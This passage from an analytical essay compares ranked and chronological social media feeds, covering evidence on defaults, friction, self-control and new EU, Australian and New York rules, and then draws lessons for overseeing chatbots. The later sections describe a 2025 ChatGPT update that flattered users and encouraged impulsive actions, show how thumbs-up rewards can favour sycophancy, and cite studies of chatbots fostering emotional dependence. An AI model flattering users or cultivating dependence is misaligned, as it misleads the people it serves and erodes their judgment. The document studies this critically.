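Instagram's tests had similar results. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, said in 2024 that the company had tried a feed of followed accounts several times. Some people were happy with it and others forgot they were using it. On average, though, people in the tests used Instagram less over time and reported being less and less satisfied with it, according to Social Media Today. In September 2026 he told Australian reporters that engagement can fall by as much as 50% without ranking and that satisfaction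 also drops steeply. He said chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*.

The satisfaction scores are the most important part of this evidence because they measure what people thought of the feed, not just how long they looked at it. But Mosseri gave no sample sizes, question wording or margins of error, and in 2026 he was arguing against a law that would make it easier to turn ranking off. The averages also come from people whom Instagram had moved to the chronological feed, most of whom had not asked for it. Lower average satisfaction is a reason not to impose that feed on everyone, but it doesn't justify hiding the feed from people who want it, and an opt-out would serve those who were happy with it.

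Online shopping provides a different kind of evidence because purchases, unlike idle scrolling, cost money. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun, Zhe Yuan and colleagues report a field experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The company stopped using some customers' personal data to choose their home page recommendations. Those recommendations concentrated on fewer products, and clicks, browsing and sales fell sharply. Sellers of niche products lost the most.

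This suggests that personalization helps people find things they value. The replacement was similar to TikTok's non-personalized feed, since both show the same popular items to many people. But shopping differs from using a social network because people have usually decided they want a product before they buy it, while they may watch another video only because they failed to stop.

### What people say they want to see

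In a study of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for every post in their two feeds, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall. But they did not prefer its political posts, even though the ranking had selected those posts as the most likely to engage them.

The result supports the preference explanation for most of what people see but contradicts it for politics. How much that exception matters depends on the platform. Politics was a small part of Facebook's ranked feed in 2020, so a slight preference for its other posts could easily decide which feed someone liked better. Politics was a much larger part of X's feeds in the weeks after the 2024 election.

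Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the posts by participants' answers instead of predicted engagement. The resulting feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other party, but it also showed people more of what they already agreed with, so it would probably not satisfy critics who worry about political isolation.

Stated preferences may be no more accurate than clicks, since people might tell a researcher that they want serious journalism because it sounds respectable. But that doesn't obviously explain why they slightly favour ranking for posts in general and not for political posts, unless they are embarrassed about politics in particular.

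### How ranking makes the alternative worse

People can only choose between the feeds available to them, and years of ranking may have made the chronological one worse. "Is Ranking Good?", an employee's presentation, describes how this happens. On an unranked feed, every post by a dull acquaintance takes up space, which discourages people from adding that person as a friend. A good ranking system hides those posts, so people add many more friends. The employee wrote that friending had changed from "I care about you" to something closer to a guess that the person might share something interesting one day. Colleagues who commented on the presentation disagreed.

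When a user who followed accounts without much thought switches ranking off, the feed shows posts from all of them. The Next Web makes a similar argument about Mosseri's complaint that brands and publishers take over unranked feeds: professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and they would keep doing so without ranking. The article offers no data for this, but it fits the finding on X that people who switched the ranked feed on began following new accounts, which then appeared in their chronological feeds.

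People who chose whom to follow with a chronological feed in mind may like such feeds most. For *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) interviewed users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose main feeds are chronological. Of the 11 people asked about the feeds, 8 liked the order, mostly because they could see exactly what they had missed. One missed having software move the most relevant posts to the top. The group is tiny and self-selected, since people who dislike chronological feeds have little reason to join Mastodon. Still, it shows that some people are content with a chronological feed when they chose the network with that feed in mind.

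If this argument is right, existing comparisons understate how good a chronological feed could be for someone who had time to prune the accounts they follow. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers could do so by helping half the participants unfollow accounts before switching, then comparing the two groups' satisfaction.

### Why time spent cannot settle the question

Suppose two people each spend 60 minutes a day on a ranked feed and 45 minutes after switching to a chronological one. The platform's logs are identical for both, even though one enjoyed the extra 15 minutes and misses them, while the other had often meant to stop sooner and is glad to have the time back.

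People keep scrolling as long as the next few posts seem more worthwhile than whatever else they could be doing. Posts can seem worthwhile because people enjoy them or because they feel a momentary pull they would rather resist. Session length depends on the sum of the two, so we can't tell from it how large either one is. The table shows what each explanation predicts and which evidence could distinguish it from the others.

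| Explanation | If researchers turn ranking off | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer ranking | Time falls because the feed is worse | Satisfaction falls, and few people pick the alternative when asked on equal terms |
| Defaults and friction | No prediction, because nobody in the test has to find the switch | Uptake jumps when the default or the menu changes |
| Weak self-control | Time falls because the feed is less tempting | People choose limits on their own future use and are glad of them |
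| Everyone else is there | Time may fall a little, but friends are still on the platform | People demand much less money to leave if their friends leave too |

Two earlier results show that people can spend more time on a platform while being worse off. In Facebook's 2018 test, people scrolled for longer through a feed that seemed worse. In the 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook felt slightly better.

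Both sides of the political argument use time spent as evidence. Mosseri presents the fall in time spent as a sign that people are worse off without ranking. *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, as saying that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being". On her view, the law should reduce time spent. The Next Web points out that Mosseri said nothing about well-being or regret, the measures that could show which side is right.

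The drop in engagement after people switch feeds cannot show why others never switched. It therefore does not support the same article's suggestion that low uptake in Europe may be a sign that platforms hide the option.

### Defaults

Defaults can have very large effects even when they are easy to change and the stakes are high. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported a well-known example in 2001. An American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, with the option to leave at any time. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% participated, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before it, who had to sign up themselves for a plan with the same terms.

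An experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) is more useful for thinking about feeds because it included a version with no default. They asked people online to imagine they had moved to a new state and to decide whether to be a donor.

| Version of the question | Share who agreed to donate |
|---|---|
| Not a donor unless they change it | 42% |
| Donor unless they change it | 82% |
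| No default, must choose | 79% |

The version with no default shows which of the other two was closer to what people wanted when they had to think about it. Here, most people were willing to make the choice, but fewer did so under the opt-in default. The same test on a social network might show the opposite. If 20% chose the non-profiling feed when they had to pick, the ranked default would match what most people want, but it would still keep many others on a feed they would not have picked.

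Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 75th on a bell curve. The effects on political attitudes in the feed experiments were mostly below 0.13. The effect of defaults varied a lot between studies, and was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already owned the default option. Both probably apply to a ranked feed that someone has used for ten years.

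Small amounts of friction also matter. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues varied the pop-ups that ask web users to accept tracking. Removing the refuse button from the first screen, which added one click to refusing, raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, though each saw many pop-ups. Facebook users had to go through several steps to reach the chronological feed, and the app was already resetting their choice each time they left it when Web Foundation (2018) described it.

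### Settings that platforms offer

The best evidence on defaults inside social media apps comes from American lawsuits that forced TikTok and Meta to hand over internal documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these documents with what the companies tell European regulators. The table shows how many people used tools meant to help them control their use of the apps.

| Tool | On by default? | Share using it |
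|---|---|---|
| TikTok, daily screen-time reminder | Yes, since 2023 | 77% to 91% |
| TikTok, reminders to take a break | No | About 1.5% |
| TikTok, sleep reminders | No | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Instagram, "Take a Break" | No | 0.4% |
| Instagram, parental supervision (US teenagers) | No | 0.38% |

The default does not explain the whole contrast, because the tools also differ. A sleep reminder may appeal to fewer people than a daily limit, but probably not to only a fiftieth as many. Before launching "Take a Break", Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn it on.

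Lack of awareness alone does not explain the low figures. TikTok found that 37% of users knew it had screen-time tools, but only 1.5% used its break reminders. Even if everyone who used the reminders was in the group that knew about the tools, only about 4% of that group had turned them on. Between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the survey, told TikTok they wanted more such tools. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

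These numbers need some caution because they come largely from plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, many of the documents are undated, and most concern American users, often minors. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. But the share using each tool is a simple count from the companies' own records, so it is less open to interpretation than a quotation from an employee's email.

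Uptake of TikTok's screen-time tools was high, but their effect was small. The company's leadership accepted them on condition that they cut time on the app by no more than 5% among groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, so the limit allowed a cut of about 12 minutes. One expert report puts the reduction for minors at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Other internal figures, which NPR reported in 2024, show a fall of only about 1.5 minutes a day, from 108.5 to 107.

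The reminders were also easy to dismiss. When TikTok showed videos suggesting a break, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them. A platform can switch a tool on for everyone and still make sure it changes little. The same could happen with a feed if a company made the non-profiling option the default but filled it with posts nobody wanted to see.

Controls that leave ranking on are often weak too. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. Each volunteer used a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for each person, or none for a control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

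| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

After someone pressed YouTube's "Not interested" button, roughly nine in ten of the unwanted recommendations still appeared. In a separate Mozilla survey, 39% of people who had used YouTube's controls felt the controls had made no difference. YouTube replied that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, and that doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable aim, but it means a user who wants less of a subject has no effective way to say so.

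Users who find that one feed control does little may not try others. Chapman and Steinberg cite a figure that only 0.029% of Instagram users pressed "Not Interested" between November 2023 and April 2024. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that let users reach Instagram's topic controls, called "Your Algorithm", with gestures in the feed instead of through a buried menu. A reporter at Social Media Today predicted that people would not use them. If the gestures greatly increase use, that would be good evidence that the controls had been too hard to reach.

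### Self-control

Many people say they use social media more than they want to. In an Instagram survey of nine countries that emerged in the lawsuits, 38% of respondents felt they had spent more time on the app than they wanted, and nearly 20% reported a problem controlling their time. Saying so in a survey is easy, so a stronger test is whether people limit their use when they have the chance.

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers randomly offered some of them $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over 20 days. They also randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits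 on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could lift one mid-session.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of the payment while it lasted | 56 minutes a day less |
| Effect in the three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes a day less |
| Effect of the limits, with no payment | 22 minutes a day less |
| Use beyond what people had predicted for themselves | About 6 minutes a day |

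A person with perfect self-control would not need a limit, because they would stop when they wanted to. The 22 minutes therefore show that people expected to use their phones more than they thought they should. The reduction persisted after the payments ended, which shows that use is a habit, since using the apps less for three weeks made people want them less afterwards.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put these results into an economic model and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. In simplified form, the payment was worth $50 / 20 = $2.50 for each hour avoided and cut use by 56 minutes, so a price of $1 an hour would cut it by about 22 minutes, as the limits did. People therefore behave as if temptation made an hour on these apps seem about $1 more attractive than they judge it to be beforehand.

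That covers only the temptation that people foresee and act on. They also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, which suggests further temptation that they do not foresee. Adding the two gives 28 minutes, or 18% of use. The published estimate is higher mainly because the full model includes long-run effects. Less use today weakens the habit, which lowers use tomorrow, until use settles at a new level.

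The 31% depends on the model, while the 22 minutes is a direct experimental result. Both come from people who volunteered for a study about phone use in the first year of the pandemic, so they may have been keener than most to cut down. The estimate covers everything people do on these apps, including messaging, browsing and endless scrolling, so it can't show whether a ranked feed is harder to resist than a chronological one.

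Ranking seems likely to make it harder for people to limit their use, since it tries to predict what will hold their attention. An internal TikTok document said that variable rewards are what make the app "so addictive". But no published study appears to have tested this directly, which would require randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed and then offering everyone the same limits. If the people with the ranked feed set stricter limits, or gained more from them, ranking would be part of the problem.

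Weak self-control could still explain why people return to the ranked feed after leaving it. Someone may choose the chronological feed with a clear idea of how they want to spend the week, then be tempted back a few days later when the ranked feed is one tap away. The repeated use of LinkedIn's feed setting is consistent with this, but also with people trying the other feed and not liking it.

### Everyone else is there

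Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied why people use platforms they might prefer did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers told students that their answers could determine who was paid to deactivate, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They then asked the same question, but supposing that most other students at the same university would deactivate too.

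| Average value to a user, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Must be paid to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |

The students would not give up the apps without being paid, so by the usual economic measure they valued them highly. But the average student would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. The two valuations differ by $87 for TikTok and $57 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, because each person stays to avoid missing out on what the others are doing, which gives the others a reason to stay.

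The second question is harder to answer than the first. People know roughly what a month without an app is like, but few have lived on a campus where nobody has it, so the students had to imagine it. Some may also have answered based on whether they thought TikTok was good for society rather than how they would feel about their own month. Students on one campus are also unusually closely connected, and a retired person whose friends are spread across several apps may feel much less trapped.

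This argument explains why people stay on a platform better than why they stay with its ranked feed. Someone who switches to a chronological feed keeps their account, friends and messages, and nobody else needs to know. The argument does apply to feeds in two weaker forms. People who leave the ranked feed may miss the viral posts that others are talking about, particularly on TikTok, where most of what people share comes from the "For You" page. Their choice can also affect their friends. Mosseri said that when people with a following-only feed used Instagram less, they sent fewer likes, comments and messages, so their friends began to use it less as well.

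A study could measure both effects by adapting the students' two questions. It would ask people how much they would need to be paid to switch to a chronological feed on their own, and how much if all their friends switched too. If the two amounts were similar, people's choice of feed would not depend on what their friends chose, and the trap would apply only to being on the platform.

### What a better switch would change

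A switch that is easy to find and stays on would reduce friction, and a prompt with two equal choices would also remove the default. Australia is about to try this. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation in late November 2026 (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). The government's plan would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose what their default feed contains (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*). According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the choice would stay in place each time a person signs in, and platforms have 12 months to prepare.

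The law firm Mallesons noted that the draft published in September did not contain the feed choice itself, and that the minister would probably introduce it using a power to require particular tools. The government rejected a stronger version, in which the ranked feed would be off until people asked for it. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that safety advocates and the Greens had called for that version, and Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts agreed with them.

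The weaker version, a prompt that favours neither feed, is the better experiment because it shows what people choose when they have to decide. If platforms turned ranking off for everyone, most people might keep the chronological feed only because it was now the default, just as most now keep the ranked one. If about a fifth of Australians respond to the prompt by choosing the feed of followed accounts, as the six-country survey suggests, defaults and friction would account for most of the difference between that figure and the tiny share on LinkedIn. If only 2% or 3% do, most of the survey answers didn't reflect what people would choose, and people like the ranked feed more than they admit.

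The wording and layout of the prompt will strongly affect which feed people choose. A company that writes "Keep your personalized experience" on a bright button and puts the alternative in grey text below would in effect make the ranked feed the default again. Australia's regulator would have to check the design on each app, as Bits of Freedom had to do in the Netherlands.

A better switch would help only partly with self-control. The limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment worked because people set them in advance and could not undo them at once. People also make a lasting feed choice in advance, but they can undo it immediately. A tab beside the ranked feed doesn't require even the advance choice. Wells said that Australians would "have the ability to make that choice over and over", which keeps them from being locked into one feed but also makes it easy to return to the ranked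 feed on impulse. The EU's rule that users can change their preferred ranking "at any time" has the same effect. A platform could let users choose to lock their feed setting for a week, much as the phone app in the experiment did for a day. It is unclear whether the EU rule allows a voluntary lock, and companies have little commercial reason to offer one.

One person switching feeds can't release people from a collective trap, because everyone else's feed stays the same. Only a change that reaches most users at once could do that, such as a new default or an order to alter the ranking itself. The European Commission called for changes of this kind in its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

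Improving the opt-out switch wouldn't help people who stay because they prefer the ranked feed, but some of them might want a better alternative. Platforms could fix some of what these people dislike about chronological feeds without profiling them. They could limit how many posts each account can place on the screen, which would address the problem Mosseri described with brands and publishers. They could also keep demoting sources with a record of false stories, and offer to help people prune accounts they followed when doing so had no downside. No law requires any of this, and a company that earns more from its ranked feed has little reason to improve the alternative.

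## What do these findings imply for oversight of AI systems?

The feed experiments and the opt-out data support four lessons for people who oversee AI systems. Researchers, campaigners or regulators have argued for each lesson in the case of social media. Applying them to chatbots is mostly inference, although JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, also draws on social media policy for lessons about chatbots.

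| Lesson | Finding behind it | Who argues it for social media |
|---|---|---|
| An opt-out protects few people if it is hidden, resets or leads to a worse product | TikTok's default-on screen-time reminder reached at least 77% of users, its optional break reminder about 1.5% | EDRi and Bits of Freedom |
| Removing a system after long use can miss its influence | On X, switching ranking on moved opinions, but switching it off did not | Gauthier and colleagues |
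| Results depend on who controls the test | Meta ruled out newly invented feeds in the 2020 project | Michael Wagner, the project's observer |
| Changing the goal may do more than offering an exit | Demoting hostile posts warmed feelings towards the other party, while chronological feeds had no measurable effect | The European Commission, in its findings on TikTok and Meta |

### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

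On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law for any business that targets people in the EU. Services would have to let adults turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or foreseeably do so, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 17 of the proposal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward regular use, and certain AI interactions. A draft seen by Bloomberg covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people chatting, according to the Serbian report *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026).

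Consumer law mainly concerns buying and selling. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service would also count as a "transactional decision". A design that keeps someone scrolling could then break the law even if that person never pays for anything.

The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have switched off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it rejected the rule partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, expects a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported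 EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, but the uptake data support the criticism, since few people turn on settings that start switched off.

Other parts of the proposal would make a switch harder to undermine. A blacklist would ban making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision. Campaigners have accused YouTube of similar practices. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that a general ban on manipulative interfaces would also cover designs that the Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves to other laws. Neither rule would help people who find the switch easily but dislike the feed they get afterwards, as Sitra's reviewers did on TikTok.

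The Commission expects its proposed measures to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is about €30 per person and includes the value of lost time. The estimate therefore depends on how much of their time online people would rather have back, which can't be measured from usage logs. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the European Consumer Organisation welcomed the proposal. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

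### Non-personalized feeds as the default for minors

For children, lawmakers are moving from off switches to protective defaults. The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Its duties would apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Social media and video platforms could not use designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. This proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

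The KIDS Act would also stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on services with certain risky features. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* lists these as recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from outside a user's subscriptions, open livestreaming and contact with strangers. Every large platform has at least one of these features, so the limit would cover them all. In theory, a network could escape the limit by dropping all of them, which would give companies a commercial reason to build a good feed without profiling, but few are likely to give up that much.

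The European Parliament had asked for more, including a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Child Helpline International's *A childhood free of exploitation* (2026) asks for such systems to be off by default for children, but suggests basing recommendations on "active signals" such as likes and reposts. This would remove passive signals such as lingering on a video, but likes and reposts are also engagement, and platforms already rank by them, so the feed could still favour whatever provokes a reaction.

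New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts feeds based on a minor's past likes or other engagement unless a parent consents. The state published its detailed rules on July 28, 2026. They also ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and require large platforms to use outside systems to check ages (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). The rules take effect on January 25, 2027. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has asked a federal judge to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). California passed a similar law in 2024, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025.

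Age checks would make it more work to keep a personalized feed than to leave it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Adults in New York will have to prove their age to keep scrolling a personalized feed, so those who don't bother would probably end up with the non-personalized one. Researchers could learn a lot about why people stay with ranked feeds from how many adults complete the check.

The New York rules would also change the feeds of whole groups of friends at once, which the feed experiments did not do. If the court lets the rules take effect, researchers could compare New York teenagers with those in neighbouring states, or 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. Some children would start on a non-personalized feed without ever having used a ranked one.

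### Testing people before they use a system

People who had used X's ranked feed for years still followed the accounts it had led them to, which may be why switching it off changed so little. Similarly, someone who stops using a chatbot after two years may keep the opinions it reinforced and the habit of not asking friends for advice. A trial that takes the chatbot away for a month would then show little change, which could be mistaken for evidence that the chatbot had little influence.

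Evaluators can avoid this by assigning people at random before they first use a system, or by keeping a lasting holdout group. Companies already run holdouts for their own purposes. This suggests that regulators should ask for them when a company launches a feature such as memory, which lets a chatbot use past conversations.

The group need not be large. Suppose a company wants a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 s.d., about the smallest effect the 2020 experiment could detect, at the usual 5% significance level. If it can measure the outcome for everyone else too, the other users add almost no chance error, and the required holdout is

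(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 8,700 people.

That is less than 0.01% of a service with 100 million users. If the outcome is measured by surveying two equal groups, each group needs about 17,400 people.

In a holdout, a company keeps a feature from some of its users, but it can't stop them from using a rival chatbot that has it. Withholding a useful feature for a year also disadvantages those users, especially if people rely on it for health or study. Most adults who would volunteer for a chatbot trial have already used one, so tests that start before first use will mostly have to involve new features or young people who are just starting to use chatbots.

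### Who runs the test

Each way of studying a platform gives researchers control over different things.

| Arrangement | What researchers could do | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| With the platform (Facebook and Instagram, 2020) | Change the real feed on phones and computers, and use the platform's logs | Meta held the data and ruled out new feed designs |
| Without the platform (X, 2023 and 2024) | Choose their own questions and designs | They relied on participants' reports, or on extensions that worked only on computers |
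| Data access under Article 40 of the DSA | Request internal data, including results of past tests | They cannot assign anyone to a feed |
| The Commission's evaluations under the AI Act | Examine a model directly | They examine the model, not its users over time |

Article 40 is the newest option for outside researchers. Since October 29, 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or minors. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or releasing them would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

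The Commission's detailed rules list A/B test results among the data that researchers can request. An approved team could therefore ask for the full results of Instagram's feed tests, which Mosseri only summarized. The DSA also requires platforms to give researchers access to publicly visible data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

Article 40 covers only designated platforms and search engines. CCDH (2026), a group that campaigns against online hate, asked the EU in May 2026 to designate large standalone chatbots as search engines. It also wants the EU to make chatbots a separate category in its 2027 review of the law.

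The AI Act gives the Commission more direct powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand a model's technical documentation, which must state what the model is "designed to optimise for", and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can evaluate the model if this information is not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to help and demand access to the model through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

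These powers give the Commission deeper access to the technology than the 2020 academics had. It could use them to test how often a model agrees with false statements, but not how a year of such agreement affects users. Measuring that would require a trial with people, and the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets independent researchers apply for a company's usage data.

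### Overseeing the goal

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company required to offer an off switch still has an incentive to make the rest of its product hard to leave. Overseeing the goal a system optimizes for would also reach users who never change their settings. The feed experiments fit this argument, but without a direct comparison of the two approaches, we can only infer that changing the goal does more than offering an off switch.

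A 2025 ChatGPT update shows how changing a chatbot's training goals can change its behavior. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its published account, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

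Training with rewards makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that score highly. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.70 on the company's main quality measure and a flattering one scores 0.50, but users give a thumbs-up to 40% of candid replies and 80% of flattering ones.

reward = quality + weight × share of thumbs-up

With a weight of 0.25 on users' ratings, the candid reply scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70. With a weight of 1, the candid reply scores 1.10 and the flattering one 1.30. The flattering reply scores higher at any weight above 0.5, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

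OpenAI's usual checks missed the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. A regulator that looked only at user satisfaction would have approved it too. Asking what had changed in the reward would at least have alerted the regulator to the need for a sycophancy test.

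The episode involved users' approval of single replies, so it is not evidence that companies train chatbots to maximize time spent with them. Overseeing the goal also has limits, because even OpenAI did not foresee the effects of its new reward. Regulators would need to test how the model behaves as well as read the documents.

### What "off" would mean for a chatbot

A feed ranker orders posts that already exist, so a platform can remove it and show the newest posts first. A chatbot has no equivalent chronological option, because the model writes each reply and its training on people's ratings has already shaped how it writes. Users can turn off some of the features around the model, but not the effects of that training.

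| What someone turns off | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier chats | Replies tailored to that person's history | A model trained on other people's approval |
| Companion features and messages inviting the user back | Some of the pull to return | The same style of reply |
| Agreeable tone, through a setting or a written instruction | Some of the flattery | The same model, which may follow the instruction imperfectly |
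| All training on human ratings | The approval signal itself | A model that continues text but is poor at answering questions |

Turning off a chatbot's memory is like switching to TikTok's non-personalized feed, because what pleased other users still shapes the output. It may still reduce sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave them to several models as context. A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

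In May 2026 the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The proposed KIDS Act would turn chatbot memory off by default for minors. Article 14 would stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh notes that without this exception, a chatbot could miss vital context, such as a child having mentioned suicide the night before. Article 14 also covers designs that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, but it does not expressly address how companies train the models. In the United States, two House Democrats proposed in July 2026 that developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence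 (Whitford, 2026).

Trials with people have mostly varied a chatbot's style because chatbots have no natural "off" version for comparison. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest, randomly assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

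No group in that trial went without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one helps or harms. It was also small given the size of the effects found in research on feeds. With about 327 people per mode, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 s.d. or more between two modes. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

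In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) worked around the missing baseline by adjusting a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it behaved like a friend, much as a drug trial compares doses. In trials with 3,532 people, participants found a moderately friendly version most appealing. After a month, some showed signs of attachment, such as sadness at saying goodbye, but the researchers detected no benefit to their psychological or social health.

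Agreeableness is the easiest trait to vary. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments that gave about 2,400 people either flattering or more balanced AI responses to questions about personal conflicts. A single flattering exchange made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering version more and preferred it. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings would reinforce this pattern, although one exchange cannot show whether the effect grows, fades or drives people away over months. No published trial appears to have randomly switched memory on or off for a large group of users and followed them for that long.

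### The case against intervening

The null results on polarization are a good reason for caution. They contradicted the 2020 researchers' prediction, and predictions that chatbots will harm people could also be wrong. A rule based on such a prediction could make a useful product worse, as Facebook's chronological feed did by showing users more content from untrustworthy sources.

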